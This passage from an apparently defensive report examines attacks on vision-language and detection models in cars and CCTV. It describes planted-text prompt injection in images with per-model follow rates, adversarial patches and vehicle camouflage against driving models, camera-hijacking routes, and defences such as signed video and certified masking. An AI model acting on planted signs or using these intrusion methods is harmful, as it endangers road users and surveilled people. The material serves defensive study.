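A model that ignored all writing would be immune to these attacks, but it would also ignore a warning that the road ahead is closed. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. They point out that the same words can be right or wrong to follow, depending on the scene. A "turn right" board may guide a car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or send the car over a cliff.

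Seven models received an instruction from a user and a picture containing text that conflicted with it. Some of the text was helpful, such as a copyright warning on a picture the user wanted to edit, and some was misleading. The measured tasks were image editing and handling household objects. A trial counted as a success for the text if the model's plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's.

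The proposed remedy calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second classifies them as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the task, and the third uses that classification to make the plan.

| Model | Misleading text followed: before → after remedy | Helpful text followed: before → after remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
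| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

GPT-5 followed misleading text 0% of the time, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful text. It could read the words well but hardly used them in its plans. A test with only planted signs would have ranked it among the safest models.

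GPT-4o followed misleading text in only 8% of these trials, far less often than in CHAI. CHAI asked the model an open question about what to do and optimised the sign, while Chang and colleagues gave it a clear instruction and placed plain text in a corner of the picture. More persuasive wording raised GPT-4o's rate in image editing to 29%, although the longest version reduced it to 5%. An operator should therefore test the product with its actual prompt, because a rate measured with another prompt may be far too high or too low.

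The remedy has weaknesses too. When an attacker with full access to a Qwen model hid the instruction in faint pixel noise, the model still followed misleading instructions in 34% to 56% of trials. Compressing the picture first reduced this to between 3% and 8%. The remedy also needs three calls instead of one, and the added delay matters in a moving car. The researchers argue that an attacker who knows about the remedy would find it harder to deceive both the reading and the judging stage than to deceive one. Buyers should ask for a test of that claim on the finished product.

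The study covers driving only in worked examples based on edited street scenes. Without the remedy, the model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right and drove on past a "road closed" sign, but with the remedy it handled both correctly. These examples show that the method can work on road scenes, but not how often it does.

### Patches without words

Vision-language models remain vulnerable to ordinary adversarial patterns. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a simulated bus shelter and a motorway billboard and tested the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack.

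The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds at one frame every half second. Waiting for the same recommendation on three to five frames before acting would not have stopped the attack.

In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Kong, Yu and colleagues covered an entire simulated vehicle with a pattern designed to disturb the image-processing layers of these models. Against Dolphins, one such model, the pattern succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, an average of 54%. The best earlier method averaged 24%, and a random texture never succeeded.

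A model can describe a scene correctly and still choose the wrong action. At the pedestrian crossing in the study by Fernandez and colleagues, LeapVAD's descriptions under attack still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. These figures total more than 100%, so it did both in at least 16% of frames. A test that checks only the model's description would miss these failures.

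Both studies used simulation, so neither shows how well the patterns survive printing and a real camera.

### Which cars and cameras use these models

None of these studies tested a production car or a CCTV product. According to Ling and colleagues, vision-language models are currently too slow for safety-critical driving control and mostly help with interpretation and explanation. Liao, Qi and colleagues found in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) that most driving systems that plan with such a model are closed commercial products, and they tested two designs that they rebuilt from published papers.

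One of the two, DriveVLM, came from the Chinese car maker Li Auto and Tsinghua University. Li Auto began supplying a related system to customers in 2024. In that system, a fast model drives while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual conditions, such as restricted lanes, and sends recommendations to the fast model. In 2025, the company announced a successor that combines the two roles. A misleading sign could do more harm there, because the model that reads the sign also plans the car's path.

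In surveillance, these models mainly help people search footage and understand alerts. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, sells recorders that find video from a typed description. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, introduced written descriptions of motion alerts in 2025. Some search products probably only compare a vector for the picture with a vector for the typed words. A word printed on a jacket might still affect their results, much as lettering on a civilian car misled CloudTrack, even though these products cannot follow written instructions.

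The published rates are therefore weak evidence about any particular product. Suppliers have also released newer versions of many of the models tested. An operator should ask the supplier whether the product uses a vision-language model, what prompt the model receives, and whether the model's answer can trigger an action without human approval.

### A test scored by the action taken

The test needs a scene where the correct action is known, such as a clear lane on a closed track or an empty platform at night. Testers run the test under five conditions, keeping the boards the same size and in the same position where possible.

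| What is in view | Correct result on a clear road |
|---|---|
| No board | Car continues |
| Harmless text, such as a shop advert | Car continues |
| Genuine "road closed" sign with barriers further on | Car stops or takes another route |
| Planted instruction to stop | Car continues |
| Genuine sign and a planted instruction to proceed | Car stops or takes another route |

Another pair of runs should use the same words in different settings, such as a "turn right" board at a real diversion and the same board on an open road. A filter that looks for forbidden words cannot get both right. Testers should also vary the distance, angle, colours and language, and include text that names the product.

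Testers should score the car on whether it brakes, turns or continues, and at what speed. They should score the station's system on whether it raises or suppresses an alert, or leaves the right person out of the search results. At the station, they can compare results for volunteers wearing plain jackets, jackets with harmless lettering, jackets with a false label such as "staff", and a genuine staff uniform. They should save the model's written explanation to help find the cause of a failure, but not count it as the result.

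A model can give different answers to the same picture on different runs, so testers should repeat each condition. They should also record the model version and prompt, and repeat the test when either changes.

The following invented counts show why blocking all text fails. Each system faces 100 planted signs, 100 genuine signs and 100 harmless ones.

| System (invented counts) | Planted signs followed | Genuine signs missed | Harmless signs that changed the action | Total errors |
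|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows any text | 80 | 4 | 10 | 94 |
| Blocks all text | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Judges each sign | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

The blocking system still acts correctly at 40 of the genuine signs because it detects cones or a barrier. Chang and colleagues' measurements support the general pattern. When they removed all visible instructions from the pictures given to a GPT-4o image editor, it followed neither the misleading nor the helpful text.

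Real roads have far more genuine signs than planted ones. If a fleet passes 10,000 signs that require action and ten are planted, then at the invented rates the blocking system misses about 5,990 genuine signs. The system that follows any text misses about 400 and follows eight planted ones. The judging system misses about 600 and would probably follow one planted sign at most. It makes more errors in total than the system that follows any text, so it is worth using only if following a planted sign does much more harm than missing a genuine one. That may well be true, because an attacker can choose the place where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

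## Securing cameras, live feeds and stored footage

An intruder who controls a camera or its recorder can deceive recognition software without a planted sign or a patterned jacket. They can replace live video with false or old pictures, so that both the software and staff respond to a scene that isn't there. They may also watch or copy the footage, which exposes everyone who appears in it. Other intruders may disable the camera or use it to reach other computers on the same network.

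Staff can quickly notice a disabled camera if someone is watching, because the screen goes blank. Stealing footage doesn't change the picture, so the theft can continue unnoticed for years.

### Three ways in

An IP camera sends its video over a network and contains a small computer, usually with a login page. Many IP cameras ship with the same default password, and their owners never change it. The camera's software, called firmware, may also contain flaws. When a manufacturer releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so a camera that never receives the update becomes easier to attack.

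Cloud relays are a more recent weakness. A home router normally blocks incoming connections, so the camera opens an outgoing connection to the manufacturer's server. The owner's phone connects to the same server, which passes the video along. This is safer than exposing the camera directly to the internet, but every customer depends on the server to check who may view each camera's video.

| Weakness | Footage watched or copied | Footage replaced | Device disabled or used to reach others |
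|---|---|---|---|
| Default or guessed password | Intruder opens the live view or recordings | Intruder with administrator rights points the recorder at another video source | Intruder switches the camera off or locks out its owner |
| Old firmware | A flaw gives access to video without a login | Intruder's program on the camera sends other pictures | The program attacks other devices on the network |
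| Badly secured cloud relay | One flaw exposes many customers' cameras | The relay accepts video without checking who sent it | Intruder cuts off many cameras at once |

Costin describes a test in which Obermaier and Hutle examined four cloud-based surveillance systems and found flaws in every one. Without touching the equipment, an attacker could eavesdrop on private video, insert a forged stream, or block the service and blackmail its users. The causes included weak passwords, poor authentication and a fallback to unprotected connections. The test is at least ten years old, so its results are weak evidence about current versions of those products.

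Attackers can also use a camera to get into a well-defended organisation. The ransomware group Akira attacked one in 2025, but the organisation's security measures stopped the first attempt. According to 404 Media, the group then succeeded through an unsecured webcam. Cameras often lack the protective software that organisations install on office computers, so an intrusion on a camera is less likely to raise an alarm.

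Most attackers don't need a particular camera. If 1% of 45,000 cameras still have a known default password, trying that password once on each would open about 450. A person trying to enter one specific station has much worse odds, but a criminal group or intelligence service can access whichever cameras it finds open and decide later which views are useful.

### The Dutch advisory of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, warned in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026) that at least one Russian intelligence service was systematically breaking into IP cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. The service ran image recognition software on the footage to search for military vehicles and their cargo.

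The attackers used internet scanning services to find devices, picked out cameras by features such as the brand name, and tried to break in. This often took little skill because the cameras had default passwords, old firmware or unchanged factory settings.

The footage showed military transport routes, arms deliveries to Ukraine and where Ukrainian soldiers were. According to the agencies, the Russian service used this information differently in Ukraine than it did elsewhere.

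| | Ukraine | Other EU and NATO countries |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to cameras | Observed | Observed |
| Collection of military intelligence | Observed | Observed, including on matters unrelated to the war |
| Use in military attacks | Observed in some cases, in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment | Not observed |

The agencies warned that Russian military units could use the same methods in a future conflict. This is a judgement about capability, and the advisory contains no evidence of a planned attack outside Ukraine. Nieuws.nl's *Russische dienst hackt IP-camera's langs militaire routes* (2026) reports that the services found "a small number" of hacked private cameras along military transport routes in the Netherlands and warned the owners.

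AIVD and MIVD did not publish the total number of cameras, the name of the Russian service, or details of the recognition software. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the searches worked. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* reports that Moscow has repeatedly denied conducting malicious cyber operations against Western countries. The Dutch government was confident enough to summon the Russian ambassador, according to The Public's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras*.

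An earlier case from Kyiv supports part of the Dutch account. Ukraine's security service said that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras there and used them to prepare and adjust strikes on the city. Ukraine is a party to the war, but IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine* also cites one of the cameras' owners. His camera had begun moving on its own, but he thought little of it. After the strike of 2 January 2024, he found its footage on Telegram, showing an air-defence battery operating outside his window. 404 Media reports that Ukraine has blocked 10,000 internet-connected cameras to prevent such leaks.

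### What recognition software adds to stolen footage

Without recognition software, most stolen footage is worthless because nobody has time to watch it. Suppose an intelligence service has access to 1,000 roadside cameras:

1,000 cameras × 24 hours = 24,000 hours of video a day

If each analyst watched one feed at normal speed for an eight-hour shift, the service would need 3,000 shifts a day to cover all 24,000 hours of footage. If each analyst watched four feeds at four times normal speed, it would still need about 188 shifts a day, and tired analysts would miss a lot.

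Software can instead examine one frame per second from every camera, or 1,000 frames a second in total. A modern graphics processor can run a small detector on several hundred frames a second, so a handful of processors could keep up. Suppose the cameras record two million vehicle passages a day, of which 100 involve military vehicles. The detector finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 2,000. An analyst spends ten seconds checking each flagged passage:

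(80 + 2,000) × 10 seconds ≈ 5.8 hours

| Method | Human viewing time per day |
|---|---|
| One feed at normal speed | 24,000 hours |
| Four feeds at four times normal speed | 1,500 hours |
| Detector that wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles | 56 hours |
| Detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of other vehicles | 5.8 hours |

The vehicle counts and error rates are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. With ten times as many false flags, seven analysts could still do the work.

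In the better of the two detector cases, only about 4% of flags are correct. A station could not send officers after alerts that unreliable, but a spy loses only ten seconds on each false flag. Missed vehicles also matter less when several cameras cover a route. If three cameras each have an independent 80% chance of detecting a convoy, at least one will detect it 99.2% of the time. The chance would be lower if a tarpaulin made the same lorry hard to recognise at every camera.

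Image recognition also makes old recordings useful. An analyst who learns of a delivery can search last month's footage for the lorry, and with a vision-language model may need only to type a description. It is therefore outdated for an owner to judge a camera's risk by whether anyone would want to watch its footage.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported that Israel had had access to Tehran's traffic camera network for years. The report followed the Israeli air strike that killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on 28 February 2026. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the report, cites two anonymous sources familiar with the matter, who said that nearly all the cameras had been compromised and that their encrypted images were sent to servers in Israel.

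One camera showed where bodyguards parked near Khamenei's compound. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, working hours, routes and usual assignments to files on each of them. The camera therefore helped reveal Khamenei's movements through his guards, even when he was out of view.

The report describes the cameras as one of hundreds of intelligence streams. Israel had also penetrated mobile phone networks, and the two sources said the Americans had a human informant, which the paper calls "even more concrete". The evidence therefore does not support the claim that hacked cameras alone located Khamenei.

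The Associated Press published a similar account from two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to a request for comment (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). Both outlets withheld their sources' names, so readers cannot tell whether the same people spoke to both. Neither account describes what the algorithms did with the pictures, so it is unclear how much of the work was image recognition and how much was analysis of phone and other records.

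The break-in was partly public knowledge. Hackers had repeatedly entered Tehran's cameras since 2021, and one group claimed in 2022 to have reached more than 5,000 of them. In September 2025, a senior member of Iran's parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections. Kang and Mednick also report that Iran found the network hard to secure because pirated copies of Windows were common and sanctions limited the country's access to current equipment.

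Iran has used cameras in the same way. According to the Financial Times, it hacked CCTV in Jerusalem during the 2025 war to see missile damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, has attributed attempts to hack cameras in 2026 to Iran. Patches already existed for all the flaws Check Point listed.

### Attempts, break-ins and exposed devices

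Reports of camera attacks often combine counts of attempted break-ins, confirmed break-ins and vulnerable devices. In September 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw attempted break-ins on Hikvision equipment in Ukraine. The attackers were trying to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2021 that can give full control of an unpatched camera or recorder. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* reports that the traffic came from four internet addresses. GreyNoise believes one attacker or group used three of them.

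GreyNoise could not confirm that any camera was compromised. The attempts coincided with heavier Russian missile and drone strikes, but the company said it could not tell whether the two were connected. Cybernews dates the activity from 2 September to 1 October but also calls it a nine-day period, so its duration is uncertain. The article also reports that the security company SonicWall counted more than 67 million attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras across UK networks in 2025. Automated tools can try the same device thousands of times, so this figure is almost no help in estimating how many cameras were compromised.

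The evidence of break-ins is stronger for cameras made by Dahua, another Chinese manufacturer. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026), the security company Hunt.io found a working directory that the attackers had left unprotected on a server. The campaign compromised more than 14,500 cameras between 17 June and 22 July 2026, mostly in Ukraine and Russia. In a separate investigation, *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026), Hunt.io identified 58 compromised cameras in Ukraine.

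The Dahua attackers exploited flaws and guessed passwords. They also generated recovery codes from the serial numbers of cameras registered with the cloud service. A recovery code lets owners regain access when they forget their password. If an attacker can work out the code, a strong password offers little protection.

The Chinese company Meari's hardware, apps and servers support more than 300 camera brands, according to Underhill (2026) in *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*. The French researcher Sammy Azdoufal found that 1.1 million devices in 118 countries, including baby monitors, were accessible through a cloud relay.

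Digitec, a Swiss retailer with its own news pages, describes two faults in Meari's camera system. The cameras sent their information through a message relay, which passes messages to any program that has subscribed to them, and the relay did not limit subscribers to their own devices. The Android app also contained an authentication key that anyone could extract and use to access all the devices. Changing the camera's password would not have fixed either fault.

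Meari initially ignored Azdoufal's warnings but later paid him a €24,000 reward, and he says it has since fixed most of the flaws. The 1.1 million figure counts devices within reach and is not an estimate of how many cameras intruders watched. Hundreds of brands share the system, so cameras from two different brands may not be independent of each other.

Counts of vulnerable cameras depend on which flaws they include. Censys' *Inside Russia's Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign* found more than 45,000 cameras in the Netherlands that anyone could reach from the internet. Almost 2,000 of the machines running them appeared to have a flaw that attackers had exploited elsewhere. When Censys counted only flaws in the camera software, the number fell to 541 services, though an intruder can often take over the whole machine through another flawed service. The company's total for the EU, NATO and Ukraine,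 more than 87,000, uses the broader count and excludes cameras with weak passwords, so the number that attackers could enter may be higher or lower.

A small proportion can still be enough for a spy. If 100 private cameras overlook a military route and an attacker can enter 4% of them, the chance of having at least one view of the road is

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A business that secures its cameras protects its premises and staff, but does little to hide a convoy that also passes 99 unsecured cameras.

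### Replaced and replayed video

Replacing a feed gives an attacker more control than a printed pattern does. An intruder who sends the recognition computer an hour-old recording of an empty platform hides everyone on the platform, whatever they wear. There are far fewer public reports of replaced CCTV feeds than of stolen footage. Besides Obermaier and Hutle's demonstration, the closest case is the Chinese tax fraud described earlier, in which two people replaced a phone camera's picture with manipulated video.

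Signed video is designed to expose this kind of substitution. The camera divides its video into short segments and computes a hash of each one, together with the segment's number, the time and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(segment n, n, time, hₙ₋₁)

The camera then signs hₙ, the segment's hash, with a private key it stores. The receiving computer uses the matching public key to check that this camera signed the segment and that nobody has changed it since. If an intruder swaps ten seconds of video, the video no longer matches its hash. If they delete a segment, the next hash refers to one that is missing.

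An old recording still has a valid signature, so the receiver must also check each frame's number and timestamp. Otherwise, it could accept last night's footage of an empty platform as live. The receiver must run these checks before the frames reach the recognition model, and the system should treat a failed check as a camera outage and alert staff. If operators verify signatures only when they export evidence for a court, they may discover months later that the software was analysing a recording.

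Signing has other limits. An intruder who controls the camera's firmware can make it sign false pictures, even if the key never leaves a secure chip. If someone holds a screen in front of the lens, the camera produces validly signed video of that screen. Recorders and cloud services that recompress the video break the original signature, so the operator has to check whether signing works along the whole route from camera to model.

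If cameras don't sign their video, staff can test whether a feed is a replayed recording. At random times, one person switches on a lamp in the camera's view or makes it flash one of 16 patterns, and a colleague checks that the live picture shows it. A recorded loop would have only a 1 in 16 chance of containing the right pattern, or 1 in 4,096 over three tests. Passing the test rules out only simple loops, because a skilled intruder could edit the live picture to remove a person and leave the lamp visible.

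### Footage from cars

Car footage may exist in several places at once. The car may store recent video, the owner may keep dashcam clips on a memory card or with a cloud service, and the manufacturer may collect selected clips. Labelling contractors may see those clips, and police or insurers may receive copies after a crash. The pedestrians and neighbours who appear in the footage usually don't know which company holds it.

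In the best-documented case of misuse, groups of Tesla employees shared customers' videos and pictures on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, according to *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023), a Reuters report by Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin. Nine former employees described the practice. The material included crashes and embarrassing private scenes, and some former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters could not obtain the images, so its account relies on interviews.

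Car footage can also leak through a configuration error. Toyota disclosed in May 2023 that a misconfigured cloud system might have exposed video taken outside some vehicles in Japan over more than six years.

Both problems are harder to contain when manufacturers collect footage from cars for training. Engineers tend to select unusual moments, so the clips annotators see are often more sensitive than an average minute of driving. If a million cars each upload ten 30-second clips a year, the manufacturer receives about 83,000 hours of video, and a copy may remain in the training set long after the car has overwritten the original.

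A manufacturer can blur faces and number plates before annotators see the images, remove exact locations, and log who opens each clip. Blurred images are suitable for labelling lanes and signs, but blurring may remove cues that a pedestrian detector needs. If the owner asks for deletion, the manufacturer also has to find the copies held by contractors. Removing a clip from the training set does not change models already trained on it. Anyone who can add or alter clips before training could poison the next model, so the stored clips need protection against changes as well as copying.

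### What each control reduces

Some controls reduce all three harms, but each leaves a gap, so operators need to combine several. The table covers the main controls, most of which AIVD and MIVD recommend to camera owners.

| Control | Footage theft | Replacement | Disabling or reaching other systems | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Insiders and cloud relays |
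| Narrower view | Reduces what a thief sees | No effect | No effect | Cameras that can turn remotely |
| Masking | Reduces what a thief sees | No effect | No effect | Intruders who can change settings |
| Authentication | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Flaws that bypass the login |
| Updates | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Flaws without a fix |
| Signed video | No effect | Exposes it | No effect | Infected cameras |
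| Short retention | Limits stored footage | No effect | No effect | Live viewing |

**Network separation.** AIVD and MIVD advise owners to put cameras on their own virtual network, separated from other devices, and to reach them from outside only through a VPN, an encrypted connection. Owners should not set up port forwarding, which makes the router pass incoming internet traffic to the camera. They should also turn off Universal Plug and Play, which can set up this forwarding automatically, and any other services they don't use.

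A station operator can go further and allow each camera to communicate only with its recorder and the recognition computer. At two megabits a second, one camera's continuous video totals about 21.6 gigabytes a day, and an alert administrator might notice that much data leaving the network. One 50-kilobyte still per minute totals only 72 megabytes a day, which is easier to miss. The firewall should therefore block traffic to unknown destinations, whatever its volume.

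Kang and Mednick point out that a single disloyal employee can compromise even a network with no internet connection. To limit what insiders can do, Costin cites an encryption scheme that divides the key among several people, so that no one can open the footage alone. Costin also suggests that infected cameras could send data through their infrared night lights, whose light people cannot see, and pass it from one camera to the next. This attack is a low priority for most operators, because blinking lights could carry a password but hardly live video.

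**View and masking.** The Dutch agencies recommend pointing cameras away from transport routes, ports and loading areas unless the camera's purpose requires them, and blurring any sensitive areas still in view. The station could mask a neighbouring road, for example, without affecting its view of the concourse. The camera has to apply the mask before it sends or stores the video, because if the mask is only added on the operator's screen, a thief could still get the unmasked picture.

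A privacy mask is a setting, so an intruder with administrator rights may be able to remove it. Russian agents turned hacked cameras in Ukraine towards nearby infrastructure, according to 404 Media. Where a camera never needs to move, a fixed bracket and a metal hood are better protection because they cannot be changed over the internet.

The agencies recommend a unique, complex password from the first day and a second proof of identity for anyone viewing the stream. Staff who only watch video should have accounts with limited rights, and administrators should use their accounts only for maintenance. A thief with a viewer's password could then see footage but normally could not change the video source or install software. Buyers should ask how password recovery works, because the Dahua recovery codes bypassed the password.

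According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Vaizdo stebejimo kameru pazeidziamumo vertinimas ir praktines rekomendacijos* (2026), changing the password and installing updates takes a few minutes and protects both the owner and national security. That time is realistic for a home, but at ten minutes per camera, one technician would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks, for each round of updates to 1,000 cameras. Central management software saves most of this time, but its administrator account controls every camera and so needs the strongest protection on the network.

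Updates end when the manufacturer stops supporting a camera. AIVD and MIVD advise buying cameras with several years of security support. They also advise considering the country of origin, since China, Russia and Iran run offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests, and tell owners to look for unknown cameras on or facing their property, which an outsider may have installed.

**Retention.** Deleting recordings sooner limits what an intruder can take on the first day. A station with 200 cameras that keeps video for 31 days holds 148,800 hours of footage. With a seven-day limit it would hold 33,600 hours, 77% less. But an intruder who stays for 60 days can also copy everything recorded in that time, for a total of 91 days of video under the longer limit and 67 under the shorter one, only 26% less. Short retention also destroys evidence of crimes that victims report late, so the operator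 needs a way to preserve selected clips and restrict access to them more tightly than to routine recordings.

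## Choosing defences and judging whether they hold

Passwords and signed video protect footage between the camera and the model. They don't stop attacks that use a patterned jacket or roadside poster designed to fool the model, because the camera records both correctly. Defences against these altered scenes change how the model learns, clean up each image before the model processes it, or compare the model's answer with other frames, other sensors or a person's judgement.

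### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the model's lessons. For each batch of training pictures, a program first searches for changes that mislead the current model. It keeps the correct labels on the altered pictures and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them. Yan and Yin write the goal as a contest between the two steps:

choose θ to minimise: the average, over training pictures, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause

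The training covers only permitted changes, so a model trained against faint noise may still fail against a printed shirt. The search also adds a lot of computation. If it takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, reduced the computation needed to about that of ordinary training by using each calculation both to improve the attack and to adjust the model's parameters. Each object in their training pictures had a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position. The program divided the patch into 64 parts and kept the half to which the model was most sensitive. It also added faint noise to the whole picture.

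The defence needed both the added noise and the selection of the patch's sensitive parts. The researchers measured average precision (AP), the standard accuracy score, which falls when a detector misses people or draws false boxes. A detector trained on plain square patches alone had an AP of only 1.6% against people in garments covered with an adversarial pattern. Adding the noise raised it to 24.9%, and selecting the sensitive parts of the patch raised it to about 60%.

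Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%. The gain depends on the detector, though. DN-DETR, a newer design, reached only 16.8% against one of the garment patterns after the same training.

### Filtering the picture

Before the detector runs, a filter blurs or blanks areas that resemble an attack pattern. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that attack patterns usually have much stronger contrast between neighbouring areas than ordinary surfaces do. Their filter measures this contrast at three scales and blurs areas where it exceeds a threshold. Blurring a harmless but boldly patterned shirt rarely matters, because the detector can still use the person's outline. The detector runs on four versions of each picture, so it needs roughly four times the computing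 power.

The researchers combined the filter with a detector trained against faint noise. The table compares this combination with the results of Li and colleagues, who used the same detector design and kinds of attack. In every case, the attacker knew the defence.

| Attack (digital tests) | No defence | Training against faint noise | Training against patches and noise | Filter plus training against faint noise |
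|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Patch held in front of the body | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Repeating pattern on clothes | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% | 70.1% |
| Camouflage-style clothes | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% | 54.6% |

The best results are a large improvement, but these detectors still lose much of their accuracy against an attacker who covers all their clothes. Both teams also used videos of people wearing real adversarial garments. Those videos are weaker evidence than the digital tests because the garments' designers made them earlier, without knowledge of the new defences.

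*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine filters and similar defences against 94 patch patterns on 11 detectors. Average AP was 30.7% without a defence and about 76% with each of the best three. One of the three, PAD, took around 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live alerts. It also did worse than many of the other defences on 540 frames of printed patches filmed with a phone, because it mistook people for patches and covered them up.

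Natural-looking patterns, such as pictures of animals, were harder to filter. Against two sets of them, six of the defences changed AP by between −6 and +13 percentage points. These patterns were also weaker attacks, leaving AP above 70% with no defence. Retraining on a wider range of patterns helped some filters more than others. Against one pattern absent from the new training data, a filter called SAC improved from 4% to 71%, while another, Ad-YOLO, improved from 18% to 22%.

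### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer on a given picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes this guarantee as a lower bound on performance that holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Most recent certified defences against patches cover parts of the picture.

PatchCleanser, a widely used defence, uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one will completely cover any patch of the stated size. To certify a clean test picture, a program covers it with every pair of masks in turn and checks that the model gives the correct label each time.

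If an attacker later adds a patch, one of the masks will hide it completely. The model will then give the correct label wherever the second mask goes, because each resulting picture has already been checked. A first mask in the wrong place may produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, which shows that the first label was wrong. The proof takes a lot of computation to use, since even 36 masks make 630 pairs.

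In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that uses one round of masks and needs less computation. They tested both methods on ImageNet photographs with a model that labels 84.8% of them correctly when undefended.

| Size of the square patch | Certified by PatchCleanser | Certified by CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| 2% of the picture | 62.1% | 75.5% |
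| 3% of the picture | 59.0% | 74.0% |

At 2%, PatchCleanser's proof covers about 62 of every 100 photographs. An attacker may or may not succeed on the other 38.

CertMask's higher figures call for caution because its theorems cover the masks but not the voting. The theorems show that a set number of masks, say six of 30, will completely hide the patch wherever it is. When the model's answers under different masks disagree, CertMask picks the label with exactly six votes, or the majority label if there isn't one. But if a seventh mask covers only part of the patch and the model still gives the correct label, that label has seven votes. The attacker's label can then have the other 23, and the majority rule returns the wrong answer. Buyers should ask for a proof that covers the voting as well as the masks.

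The assumptions also make both certificates less useful at the station or in the car. Each certificate covers only one patch of known size in a picture with a single label. A shirt may fill a quarter of the area around a passenger, far more than 3%, and neither certificate covers two stickers on a stop sign because they count as two patches.

Another kind of certificate, randomised smoothing, covers faint changes to the whole picture. The program adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of change against which the answer is safe:

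R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA and pB are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the safe limit R is about 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a patch that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of about 15.8, roughly 50 times the safe limit.

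Certificates have usually applied to clean test pictures rather than the picture now in front of the camera. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, explain that masking methods could not certify a picture that already contains a successful patch, because the certificate requires all the model's answers to agree and hiding the patch changes the answer. Their method uses up to four masks at a time and can certify some of these pictures. It succeeded for 35.1% of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide.

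*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certified detection, which guarantees only a warning about a harmful patch, not the correct label. That could suit a station better than a moving car, because someone at the station can look at the screen.

Certified defences still reduce the accuracy of object detectors. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single patch, the certified method ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69%, compared with 87% for the best filter. The attacker in that test had not adapted to the filter, so the filter's higher score is not guaranteed to hold against one that has.

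### Checks over time

A program can compare each frame with earlier ones. At the station, it can flag a track that ends in the middle of the concourse or changes appearance abruptly. In the car, it can wait for several detections before accepting a new object or sign.

Waiting for several detections in a row makes false objects harder to create but real ones easier to hide. In the earlier example of a car with 20 independent chances to detect a sign, waiting for three in a row cuts the appearing attack's overall success from 88% to about 1.6%, but raises the hiding attack's success from 12% to about 98%.

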